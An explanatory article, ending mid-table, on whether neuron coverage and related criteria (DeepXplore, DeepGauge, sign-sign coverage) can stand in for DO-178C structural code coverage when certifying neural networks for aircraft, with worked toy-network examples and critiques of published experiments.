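# Neuron coverage as an analogue of structural code coverage for neural networks

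## Why does DO-178C ask for structural coverage, and what happens when the software is a neural network?

Neuron coverage is the share of an artificial neural network's neurons (its small computing units) whose output rises above a chosen threshold on at least one test input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a counterpart to code coverage, which records which parts of a program a set of tests has run. In civil aviation, developers of software whose failure could endanger an aircraft must show the authorities how much of the program's structure (its statements, decisions and conditions) their tests have exercised. This share is called structural coverage. Researchers disagree about whether neuron coverage can serve the same purpose for a network. This matters in practice because developers want to use networks in aircraft to read runway signs, avoid collisions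 and guide landings.

The requirement for structural coverage comes from DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), a paper on autonomy for uncrewed aircraft, describes DO-178C as the primary document that the aviation authorities of the United States (FAA), the European Union (EASA) and Canada use to approve commercial airborne software. The number of DO-178C objectives that apply to a piece of software depends on its design assurance level (DAL), which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety.

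The level depends on how the software is used. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a network that finds and classifies airport signs in camera images. Level D is enough if the system only reads the sign out to the pilot. The same network needs level C if the system can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A if it helps to steer a fully autonomous aircraft along the taxiways.

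### Tests from requirements, coverage afterwards

Under DO-178C, the tests come from the requirements. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements refine them until a programmer can write code from them directly. For each requirement, the tester chooses inputs, including abnormal ones, works out the result the requirement calls for, and runs the program. Reviewers first confirm that every requirement has tests, then examine which parts of the code those same tests ran. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001), a NASA guide, describes both checks and their order in detail.

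In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski says that for level A software, Verocel's engineers rerun the functional tests with coverage measurement switched on, counting only tests that come from low-level requirements. He says the industry agreed to use coverage to decide when to stop testing because testing has to stop somewhere.

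The order matters because a tester who wrote tests from the code would treat the code as the standard for correct behavior, and could never notice a requirement the programmer forgot, since no line of code exists for it. Hayhurst and colleagues quote RTCA's clarification that developers may not close a coverage gap by writing a test just to execute the missed line. They have to find out why the gap exists and base any further test on a requirement.

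Even when every requirement has passed its tests, the code still needs examining, because requirements-based tests give little evidence about behaviour that nobody asked for. Programs contain structure that their requirements do not mention, and two programmers will implement the same requirement differently. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to monitor a stop light. One programmer writes `Red_On := Red_Light`, and another writes `Red_On := not Green_Light and not Yellow_Light`. The two versions agree as long as exactly one lamp is on. Testing the light at red and at green exercises everything in the first version, but it leaves the second untested with the yellow lamp on, and a coverage measurement exposes that omission. The second version also reports red when all three lamps are dead, which the first does not.

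An element that no test has exercised is therefore a clue that someone has to follow up. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, gives four explanations for uncovered code:

- A requirement exists, but nobody wrote the test for it. The yellow lamp is a case of this.
- The code does something essential that no requirement mentions, so the requirement is missing.
- The code is dead: it traces to no requirement and the software does not need it.
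- The code serves some other configuration of the system and is meant to stay inactive in this one.

The project can repair either omission by adding a test or a requirement. Dead or deactivated code may sometimes stay untested, but then the project has to make sure that it cannot run by accident. In *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, a presentation from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore and Banks (2021) say the scheme's value comes from combining requirements-based tests with structural coverage. The two together give confidence that the requirements describe the software's behaviour, including what it does not do. They add that even complete testing with full coverage does not guarantee error-free code.

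### How much coverage each level owes

Hayhurst and colleagues list the coverage objectives level by level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage owed | Requirements that tests must cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | MC/DC, decision and statement coverage | High-level and low-level |
| B | Hazardous | Decision and statement coverage | High-level and low-level |
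| C | Major | Statement coverage | High-level and low-level |
| D | Minor | None | High-level only |
| E | No safety effect | None | None |

Their 2001 tutorial describes DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, but the scheme has carried over. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) list statement coverage as a DO-178C objective for levels A to C, with the same number and in the same table as in DO-178B. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through the level D objectives and found none for structural coverage.

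Statement coverage is a weak requirement: every statement must run at least once. For example, a test with x = 2 and y = 0 runs all of the line `if (x > 1) and (y = 0) then z := z / x`, and would still do so if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Decision coverage also requires each decision to come out both true and false. For the decision (A or B), a test with only A true and a test with both false are enough. But B is false in both tests, so a program that omitted B would still pass.

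Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that hole. A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" inside it, and a decision is the whole expression that such conditions form. MC/DC requires every condition and every decision to take both values. It also requires a demonstration that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own, while the other conditions stay fixed. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give a compact example, the decision

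((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4).

Four tests achieve MC/DC for it. The last column gives one set of values that would produce each row.

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision | Possible input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | false | true | false | false | a = 1, b = 0, c = 4 |
| 2 | true | false | true | true | a = 5, b = 1, c = 0 |
| 3 | false | false | true | false | a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 |
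| 4 | false | true | true | true | a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 |

The proof of independence lies in pairs of rows:

- Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and the decision flips from true to false. That settles the condition on a.
- Tests 3 and 4 differ only in whether b = 0, and the decision flips from false to true.
- Tests 1 and 4 differ only in whether c ≠ 4, and again the decision flips.

Tests 1 and 2 alone give both values to every condition and to the decision, but they would still miss a serious mistake. If the programmer had written only (c ≠ 4), the program would return false on test 1 and true on test 2, as the full expression does. Test 3 catches the error because the full expression is false there and the shortened one is true.

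MC/DC requires relatively few tests. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1, while trying every combination needs 2 to the power n. For 36 conditions, that is 37 tests against about 69 billion, which would take about 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five level A avionics units from 1995. Of the 20,256 expressions, two had 36 conditions or more, and 16,491, about 81%, had only one. For a decision with one condition, MC/DC requires the same tests as decision coverage, one in which the condition is true and one in which it is false. All the decisions in a neural network's code have a single condition.

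### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another list, such as a score for each kind of sign. It does so in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds the products together and adds one more number, its bias. With v₁, v₂ and so on for the incoming values, w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights and b for the bias, the sum is

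u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

An activation function then turns u into the neuron's output, called its activation. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive u unchanged and replaces a negative u with zero. The last layer usually has no activation function, and a classifier's answer is the class whose neuron in that layer has the largest value.

Sun and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three neurons each. All biases are zero. The sums in the first hidden layer are 4x + y, −2y and −x + y. The layer's outputs are p, q and r, and the sums in the second hidden layer are 2p − 7q + r, 3p + 6q − 5r and −p + 4q + 9r. For the input x = 0, y = 1, the first layer's sums are 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The second layer's sums are then 3, −2 and 8, and its outputs are 3, 0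 and 8.

In a real network, a training algorithm sets the weights and biases instead of a person. It runs the network on many examples and adjusts these values until the outputs fit the desired answers as well as possible. For use on an aircraft, the simplest arrangement is to freeze the weights after training, so that the airborne computer only carries out the arithmetic, a stage called inference. The programmer writes this arithmetic, but the weights and biases determine whether the network reads runway signs or detects runway debris.

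### Why one input can cover all the code

The inference code for the hidden layers of such a network fits in a few lines:

```
for each hidden layer:
    for each neuron in the layer:
        u = bias of the neuron
        for each neuron in the previous layer:
            u = u + weight * output of that neuron
        if u > 0 then output = u
        else output = 0
```

Running the toy network on the input (0, 1) executes every line. The comparison u > 0 is true for four neurons and false for the other two. Each loop also contains a decision, whether to repeat or stop, and a complete run produces both outcomes. None of these decisions has more than one condition, so decision coverage and MC/DC coincide, and this single input meets the level A criterion for this code.

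Code coverage hardly depends on the network's weights. If we reverse the sign of every weight in the first hidden layer and run the same input, the first layer's sums become −1, 2 and −1, the second layer's become −14, 12 and 8, and the final outputs change from 3, 0 and 8 to 0, 12 and 8. The network now computes a different function, but the coverage is still 100%. Random weights, or weights learned from mislabelled data, would nearly always give the same figure, because full coverage requires only one neuron with a positive sum and one without. In a network with thousands of neurons, almost any input will produce both. The code that picks the largest output also contains a comparison, and an unlucky input can leave one of its outcomes untested, so a second input may be needed.

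Measurements by Pei and colleagues support this argument. They tested 15 networks, trained on data ranging from handwritten digits to Android malware, on ten randomly chosen inputs each. Code coverage reached 100% for every network, in most cases with a single input. Neuron coverage on the same ten inputs ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%. However, they measured line coverage of Python code, which is close to statement coverage and much weaker than MC/DC. Their result is therefore direct evidence about the statement coverage required at level C, but the argument about the MC/DC required at level A depends on the form of the code.

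DO-178C relies on developers investigating code that the tests did not run, but in a neural network there is no such code to investigate. Suppose that the tests for a sign reader contain no image of a sign in snow. If a programmer had written a separate routine for snow, coverage analysis would show that no test had run it. A network handles snow and sunshine with the same loop, which ran in full on the first image, so coverage analysis would not reveal the missing test. Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) therefore call the structural coverage objectives achievable for a network but "not representative".

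They find a problem with the earlier check too. In their proposed workflow, the trained network itself serves as the low-level requirements, since code follows directly from it. Reviewers cannot tell which function a given weight serves, so they cannot confirm that the tests cover those requirements. The problem also affects traceability, the principle that every line of code must lead back to a requirement and every requirement to code. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the process breaks down here because requirements for a network do not flow down to explicit lines of code. A reviewer can trace the multiplication in the loop above to a requirement to multiply, but not to a requirement about runway signs.

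DO-178C has a category, the parameter data item, for files such as the configuration tables and databases that avionics software uses. These files influence the program's behaviour without any change to the executable code. Dmitriev and colleagues considered putting a neural network's weights in this category but decided against it, because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a small table but, in their judgement, impossible for a large network. Ashmore and Banks describe the usual remedy for behaviour that depends strongly on data, which is to write a specific requirement for it. But people turn to neural networks for problems where they cannot write a complete and unambiguous set of requirements.

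Structural coverage of a network's code is trivial because the same decision is used for every neuron in every hidden layer, so one neuron that makes it true covers that outcome for all the others. The decision's having only a single condition does not explain this, since four in five of the avionics expressions counted also had a single condition and their coverage was still worth measuring. In conventional software, each simple decision has its own place in the program and controls its own piece of behaviour, so tests that never make it true leave a visible gap in coverage.

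Code coverage is still useful on an aircraft that carries a neural network. The operating system and hardware drivers around the network are ordinary programs, and DO-178C applies to them without modification. The inference code can also contain ordinary programming errors, such as reading past the end of an array. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, accept that code coverage tests can detect such errors, but do not regard them as the core problem of neural networks.

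Dmitriev and colleagues doubted the value of statement coverage, which level C requires, and did not measure it for the level C version of their runway sign reader. Instead, they installed two networks with different architectures, which different people had built and trained on images from different flight simulators. A monitor blocks the output whenever the two networks disagree by more than a set amount. They cited this arrangement to justify the missing coverage of both the code's statements and the low-level requirements. It is a sensible way to contain errors in flight, provided that the two networks do not make the same ones. But it does not show how much of either network's behaviour the tests have reached, which is what the coverage objectives were meant to show.

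Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka also claim that full MC/DC is trivial for a network whose activation function is tanh, a smooth curve that needs no "if", but intractable for a network with ReLU. This seems to contradict the argument about a single input. The most likely explanation is that they count each neuron as a separate decision. One could write the toy network's code that way, with the loops unrolled and a separate "if" statement for each of the six hidden neurons. The input (0, 1) would then cover only 6 of the 12 possible outcomes. Adding (0, −1) would raise the total to 11, and (0.1, 0) would cover the last one. This is easy with six neurons, but a large network would need suitable inputs for each of many thousands, and for some neurons none may exist.

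Both versions of the network compute the same outputs, but the same test covers either all of the code or half of it, depending on how someone laid out the program. The stop light had a milder form of this problem, because each layout there at least reflected a programmer's reading of the requirement. The layout of inference code reflects nothing the network learned in training. If lines of code are the wrong unit, a coverage measure for networks needs another definition of structure.

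## How do the neuron, layer and boundary coverage criteria work?

Pei and colleagues chose the neuron as the new unit. They compared it to a statement in a program, since each takes the results of earlier steps and passes on a new one. A network has no branches that skip a neuron, but a neuron with a low output has little influence on the neurons after it, and one with an output of zero has none. Neuron coverage therefore counts only the neurons that the tests drive above a threshold t:

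NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : φ(x, n) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

N is the set of neurons, T is the test suite (the set of test inputs), φ(x, n) is the output of neuron n for input x, and the vertical bars mean "number of". The formula in the 2017 paper has "for all x", but the text makes clear that one input is enough to cover a neuron.

Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with the example of a clown's face. Suppose one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. Few images activate both, so ordinary tests may never reveal that the network misclassifies a face with a red nose as a car. The example illustrates a gap in testing well, but neuron coverage would not expose it, because a photograph of a pale face and another of a red car would cover both neurons without activating them together.

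### Counting neurons in the toy network

In the toy network from Sun and colleagues, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the neurons of the second hidden layer, after p, q and r in the first. Three inputs give these outputs:

| Input | p | q | r | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
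| Largest output | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 8 |

With a threshold of zero, the input (0.1, 0) covers p, s₁ and s₂, or 50% of the hidden neurons. Adding (0, −1) covers q and s₃, and adding (0, 1) covers r, which brings coverage to 100%. The last two inputs would have been enough on their own. The unrolled code needed (0.1, 0) only to leave s₃ inactive once, which neuron coverage does not require.

Raising the threshold lowers the figure, although the tests and the network stay the same.

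| Threshold | Neurons still covered | Neuron coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | all six | 100% |
| 1 | q, s₁, s₂, s₃ | 67% |
| 2 | s₁, s₂, s₃ | 50% |
| 5 | s₂, s₃ | 33% |
| 10 | s₂ | 17% |

The second layer holds out longer simply because its outputs are larger. To make one threshold usable across layers, Pei and colleagues scaled the outputs of a layer, separately for each input, so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1:

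scaled output = (output − layer minimum) / (layer maximum − layer minimum)

They combined this scaling with a threshold of 0.75 when they compared neuron coverage with code coverage. In the toy network, s₁ is the only neuron that stays below 0.75 after scaling. Its highest scaled output is 0.8 / 1.2, about 0.67, on the first input. Coverage is therefore 83%, while the unscaled outputs would give 100% at the same threshold.

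In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected that this scaling means the same number has a different meaning for each input. In the toy network, for example, (0.1, 0) and (100, 0) have identical scaled outputs, although every non-zero unscaled output is a thousand times larger for the second. Ma and colleagues also objected to using one threshold for all neurons. Some neurons have small outputs on every input and can never pass it, while others pass it nearly every time.

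An uncovered neuron is harder to interpret than an uncovered line of code, which an engineer can read. The tests may lack the kind of image that would activate the neuron, the neuron may respond only to inputs that never occur in practice, or training may have left it permanently at zero. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested a small network that tracks the centre line of a runway and found that about a third of its neurons never rose above zero on any of the 7,386 test images. The images came from a simulator and may have lacked variety, but the coverage figure cannot show whether that was the reason.

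### Several networks as mutual checks

A tester needs to know the right answer for each input as well as how much the inputs cover. For photographs, getting the right answers normally means paying people to label them. DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built around neuron coverage, avoids this labelling through differential testing, which runs several networks with the same task on the same input and looks for disagreements. Whatever decides if a test has passed is called an oracle, and *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) classes differential testing as a pseudo-oracle.

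The search for new test inputs goes as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled image that all the networks put in the same class c, such as "car".
2. Pick one network at random as the intended dissenter, and pick a neuron that no test has activated so far.
3. Change the image in small steps that increase the sum (other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ × (dissenter's score for c) + λ₂ × (output of the inactive neuron).
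4. When the dissenter's answer differs from the others', keep the image, update the list of covered neurons and go on to the next starting image.

The user chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set the balance between the goals. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, the rate at which the sum changes with each pixel, and moves the image in that direction. The search ends when the suite reaches the desired coverage. Constraints keep the result realistic. One allows only a uniform change in brightness, another puts a single rectangle over part of the image, and a third adds small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road, but steered right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy.

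DeepXplore checks for errors by comparing the classes that different networks assign to the same image. If two networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the check misses the error when both give the same wrong answer. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, observed such shared mistakes when they used the check, and also saw it flag correct behaviour as faulty.

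From 2,000 starting inputs, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of the 15 networks. These counts do not show that neuron coverage helped, because the search targets disagreements even without the coverage term. Pei and colleagues tested the term's effect on handwritten digits by running the search with it (λ₂ = 1) and without it (λ₂ = 0). Over three runs, the term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. It also increased the average change to the pixels by 7% to 30%, which they interpret as greater diversity. They argue that diversity matters more than the count, because many disagreements can stem from one fault.

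However, they measure diversity as the distance between a new image and the image it started from. A larger distance shows that the search changed the images more, but not that the new images differed more from each other or exposed more kinds of fault.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that neuron activity is worth measuring. In a digit network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits, so which neurons are active depends on what the image shows.

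### How easily neuron coverage reaches 100%

Coverage can help engineers decide when to stop testing only if high coverage takes some effort to reach. Sekhon and Fleming report that Sun and colleagues brought neuron coverage close to 100% with 25 random test inputs. In Sekhon and Fleming's own experiment on LeNet-1, a 52-neuron network that recognizes handwritten digits, two inputs achieved 100% coverage at a threshold of zero, because most inputs activate nearly all of its neurons. After coverage had reached 100%, they found many more inputs that the network handled wrongly.

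Sekhon and Fleming also report average coverage of only 30.5% for ten random inputs on LeNet-1 and two larger digit networks, again with a stated threshold of zero. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. The stated threshold is probably a mistake, because 30.5% is exactly the average of the three figures that Pei and colleagues published for ten random inputs on networks of the same design at a threshold of 0.75.

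The threshold makes a large difference even with a full test set, as the measurements by Usman and colleagues show. These are their neuron coverage figures for the standard test set of each network:

| Network and task | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-1, handwritten digits | 100% | 62% | 31% | 24% |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 96% | 86% | 74% | 67% |
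| ResNet20, small colour photographs | 100% | 100% | 99% | 14% |
| TinyTaxiNet, runway centre line | 68% | 68% | 62% | 53% |

For ResNet20, the same 10,000 photographs give almost complete coverage at a threshold of 0.5 and very little at 0.75. The definition gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

The user also decides which neurons to count. At a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues reported 57.7% coverage for LeNet-1, while Usman and colleagues reported 24%. The figures would differ anyway because the two groups used different trained versions of the network, with accuracies of about 98% and 91%. But the percentages from Usman and colleagues also fit a total of 42 neurons instead of 52, which suggests that they left out the ten output neurons. Pei and colleagues also left out some neurons when they timed how long DeepXplore took to reach 100% coverage. They excluded the fully connected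 layers (in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer) because some neurons there were very hard to activate. With those layers excluded, DeepXplore needed about seven seconds and nine starting images for each digit network.

### Replacing the threshold with a range from training

Ma and colleagues proposed five criteria that don't use one threshold for all neurons. Three of them use a separate range for each neuron. The user runs the training data through the trained network and records each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, lowₙ and highₙ. Ma and colleagues call the range between these limits the major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. The other two criteria rank the neurons within each layer.

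| Criterion | Meaning of an uncovered item | What the user chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | No test produced an output in this part of the neuron's training range | k, training data |
| Neuron boundary coverage | No test took the neuron past this end of its range | Training data, any extra margin |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | No test took the neuron above its range | Training data, any extra margin |
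| Top-k neuron coverage | The neuron was never among the k most active in its layer | k, treatment of ties |
| Top-k neuron patterns | None, since the result is a count with no target | k, treatment of ties |

The toy network has no training data, so the ranges below come from two invented training inputs, (0, −0.5) and (0, 3). The tests are the same three inputs as before, and k is 4, so each range has four equal sections.

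| | p | q | r | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented training range | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 6 | 4 to 24 |
| Outputs on the three tests | 0.4, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.8, 0, 3 | 1.2, 12, 0 | 0, 8, 8 |
| Sections hit, out of 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Limits passed | none | upper | none | none | upper | lower |

For k-multisection neuron coverage, the user adds up the sections that the tests have hit and divides by the total number of sections:

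KMNC(T, k) = (sections hit, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

The toy network scores 9 out of 24, or 37.5%. Neuron p, for example, has sections 0.75 wide. Its outputs of 0 and 0.4 fall into the first section and 1 falls into the second, so the upper half of its range remains untested. Sun and colleagues restate the criterion more strictly, counting a neuron only when the tests have hit all of its sections, which gives the toy network a score of zero.

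One input can hit at most one section per neuron, so it cannot score more than 1/k. *DeepGini* (2019) observes that almost every test therefore has the same score, which makes the measure useless for ranking individual tests. A larger k also means that full coverage takes more tests. With k = 1,000, the three toy inputs hit 12 of 6,000 sections, or 0.2%. Ma and colleagues used values of k up to 10,000 with a test set of 10,000 digit images. At the highest k, full coverage would have required every image to fall in a different section for every neuron.

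This criterion has one advantage over neuron coverage, which is that every section can be reached by some input, because a network's outputs change continuously with its input. The input that reaches a given section may be unrealistic, such as a blend of two photographs.

Neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage count the outputs that leave the range. If U is the number of neurons that some test pushes above highₙ, and L the number that some test pushes below lowₙ, then

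NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = U / |N|

In the example, the input (0, −1) takes q and s₂ above their ranges, and (0.1, 0) takes s₃ below its range. Boundary coverage is 3 out of 12, or 25%, and strong activation coverage is 2 out of 6, or 33%.

Many neurons can never output a value below their lower limit. If a ReLU neuron was inactive at least once in training, its lower limit is zero, and its output cannot be negative. This applies to five of the six toy neurons, so no test suite could get boundary coverage above 7 out of 12, or 58%. Ma and colleagues suspected this effect when they found that strong activation coverage was higher than boundary coverage in most of their measurements.

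Both figures depend heavily on the training data. If we add (0, −1) to the invented training set, the upper limits of q and s₂ rise to 2 and 12. The tests no longer exceed them, so boundary coverage falls from 25% to 8%, even though the tests and weights are unchanged. A single unusual training image can also widen the limits and lower boundary coverage in a real network. Ma and colleagues also tried moving each neuron's limits outwards by half the standard deviation of its outputs. For LeNet-4, a digit network with 148 neurons, this reduced the boundary coverage of the standard test set from 9.1% to 0.7%.

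It is also unclear how much of this coverage a developer should want. If the training data represent the conditions of use well, ordinary test images will rarely push a neuron outside its range, so one would expect a low score. Usman and colleagues interpret their own low scores this way, having found 2.0% boundary coverage for the runway network and less than 1% for the digit networks. A tester who wanted a high score would have to look for unusual inputs, some of which the network may never receive in use.

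### Ranking the neurons in a layer

Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test:

TKNC(T, k) = |{n ∈ N : n is in the top k of its layer for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

With k = 1 in the toy network, the most active neurons in each layer are p and s₂ on (0.1, 0), and q and s₂ on (0, −1). On (0, 1), p and r tie in the first layer, and s₃ is the most active in the second. If both tied neurons count, coverage is 5 out of 6, or 83%. If the software picks only p, coverage is 67%. Either way, s₁ remains uncovered because it was never the most active neuron in its layer, even though it was active on two of the three inputs.

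The top-k pattern of an input is the list of the top-k neurons in every layer, and the criterion counts how many different patterns the tests produce. The toy inputs produce three: p with s₂, q with s₂, and the tied pair with s₃. Unlike the other measures, this one accounts for combinations across layers, so it would register the clown's red nose if both neurons ranked high enough. But testers have no useful total to measure the count against, because the number of conceivable patterns grows enormously with the size of the network and nobody knows how many of them real inputs can produce.

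Under the definition by Ma and colleagues, increasing k cannot lower top-k neuron coverage. But Usman and colleagues report coverage of 88.6% for LeNet-1 at k = 10 and 1.0% at k = 1,000. Their software must have computed a different measure under the same name, so figures from different tools can't safely be compared.

### What DeepGauge measured

Ma and colleagues tested whether inputs that expose faults change coverage under their criteria. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes, they had no method of their own for generating such inputs, so they used adversarial attacks. These algorithms make adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight, often imperceptible changes that cause the network to give a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues applied four attacks to three digit-recognition networks, and three of those attacks to two large image classifiers,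 VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They then compared the coverage from the original test images alone with the coverage from the original and adversarial images combined.

The LeNet-4 results include two contrasting attacks, JSMA and CW. CW searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it, and Ma and colleagues considered it arguably the most effective of the four attacks.

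| Criterion | 10,000 original images | With 10,000 JSMA images added | With 10,000 CW images added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-multisection, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| Neuron boundary | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Strong neuron activation | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,395 | 1,389 |

Neuron coverage, by contrast, hardly changed when they added adversarial images, at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. They concluded that neuron coverage cannot distinguish the two kinds of test data. They also concluded that higher coverage by their own criteria could indicate a better chance of finding defects, but that higher coverage does not guarantee finding new ones, in networks or in ordinary software.

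The comparison is flawed because the second test suite is twice as large as the first. Coverage can never fall when a suite grows, and another 10,000 ordinary digits would also have hit new sections and produced new patterns. Ma and colleagues did not run that control. The effect of size is clear for ResNet-50, where the 5,000 original photographs gave 4,999 different top-1 patterns, and adding 5,000 adversarial ones from either of two attacks raised the total to 9,998. Almost every image had its own pattern, so the criterion effectively measured the number of images.

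Suite size is a less likely explanation for the boundary results, since ordinary images seldom leave the training range. On ResNet-50, one attack raised boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5%. But the CW images left strong activation coverage of LeNet-4 unchanged and raised the boundary coverage of VGG-19 only from 2.8% to 2.9%. Ma and colleagues suggest that such small changes to an image alter the network's internal behaviour less. If so, boundary coverage depends on how far an input shifts neuron outputs, and an input can fool the network without shifting them much.

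These experiments date from 2017 and 2018, when researchers were asking whether the new measures detected anything that code coverage missed. Later criteria went beyond single neurons. *Themis* (2024) lists some that count combinations of neurons within a layer and others that follow paths of connected neurons through the network. The criteria from DeepXplore and DeepGauge record which outputs occurred, but not whether a change in one neuron affected a neuron in the next layer. Sun and colleagues designed sign-sign coverage, modelled on MC/DC, to check for this effect.

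## How was MC/DC carried over to neurons?

MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own. Applying it to a neural network requires defining what counts as a decision, a condition and a change. Sun and colleagues proposed definitions in 2018, in the paper that introduced the toy network, treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Sun, Huang and colleagues published an extended journal version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, in 2019. Ashmore and two co-authors worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the UK Ministry of Defence partly funded the research.

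A neuron is similar in form to a decision such as ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4). The decision combines several conditions into one result, and the neuron combines several outputs of the previous layer into one number. Sun and colleagues also cite research suggesting that neurons in deeper layers respond to more complex features of the input. They conclude that tests should exercise both the presence of each feature and the effect of simpler features on a more complex one. In a photograph classifier, that effect might be the influence of a neuron that responds to wheels on one that responds to cars.

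### Sign changes and value changes

A condition in a program changes when it goes from true to false or back. The closest equivalent in a ReLU network is a neuron that switches on or off. Sun and colleagues give each hidden neuron a sign for each input, based on its sum u before ReLU:

sign = +1 if u ≥ 0, and −1 if u < 0

A neuron undergoes a sign change between two inputs if its weighted sum is positive for one and negative for the other. A sum of exactly zero counts as positive, although the neuron's output is then zero.

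A neuron's value can also change a great deal without crossing zero. The user supplies a function g that defines when such a change is significant. For example, g might be true when the two values differ by at least a threshold d, or when one is more than d times the other. If g is true, the neuron has undergone a value change.

Combining the two kinds of change in the condition with the same two in the decision gives four criteria. A pair of neurons in adjacent layers meets each criterion if two inputs produce the required changes while every other neuron in the condition's layer keeps its sign.

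| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-sign (SS) | Changes sign | Changes sign |
| Value-sign (VS) | Changes value, keeps its sign | Changes sign |
| Sign-value (SV) | Changes sign | Changes value, keeps its sign |
| Value-value (VV) | Changes value, keeps its sign | Changes value, keeps its sign |

SS is the closest to MC/DC. Sun and colleagues added the other three because on-off switching misses some of a network's behavior. In the toy network, the inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) give p, q and r the same signs, but the sum of s₃ falls from 8 to −0.5, so the decision switches even though no condition does. VS covers such cases. SV and VV are meant for large changes in a neuron that stays on, because a classifier's final answer depends on the sizes of the values in its last layers.

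The 2018 version defines the criteria for single neurons. The journal version extends them to sets of neurons, which Sun and colleagues call features. A set changes sign only if every neuron in it does. Grouping neurons makes the criteria easier to apply to very large networks, but a condition can then be a set of neurons rather than a single one.

### Counting the pairs

For any of the four criteria, coverage is the share of neuron pairs for which the test suite contains two suitable inputs:

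M(T) = |{α ∈ O : some x₁, x₂ ∈ T cover α}| / |O|

O is the set of pairs, α is one pair and T is the test suite. Any two inputs in the suite can be used together, so a suite of 100 inputs has 4,950 possible combinations.

The toy network has nine pairs between its two hidden layers. The three inputs that gave 100% neuron coverage produce these signs:

| Input | p | q | r | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
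| (0.1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + | − |
| (0, −1) | − | + | − | − | + | + |
| (0, 1) | + | − | + | + | − | + |

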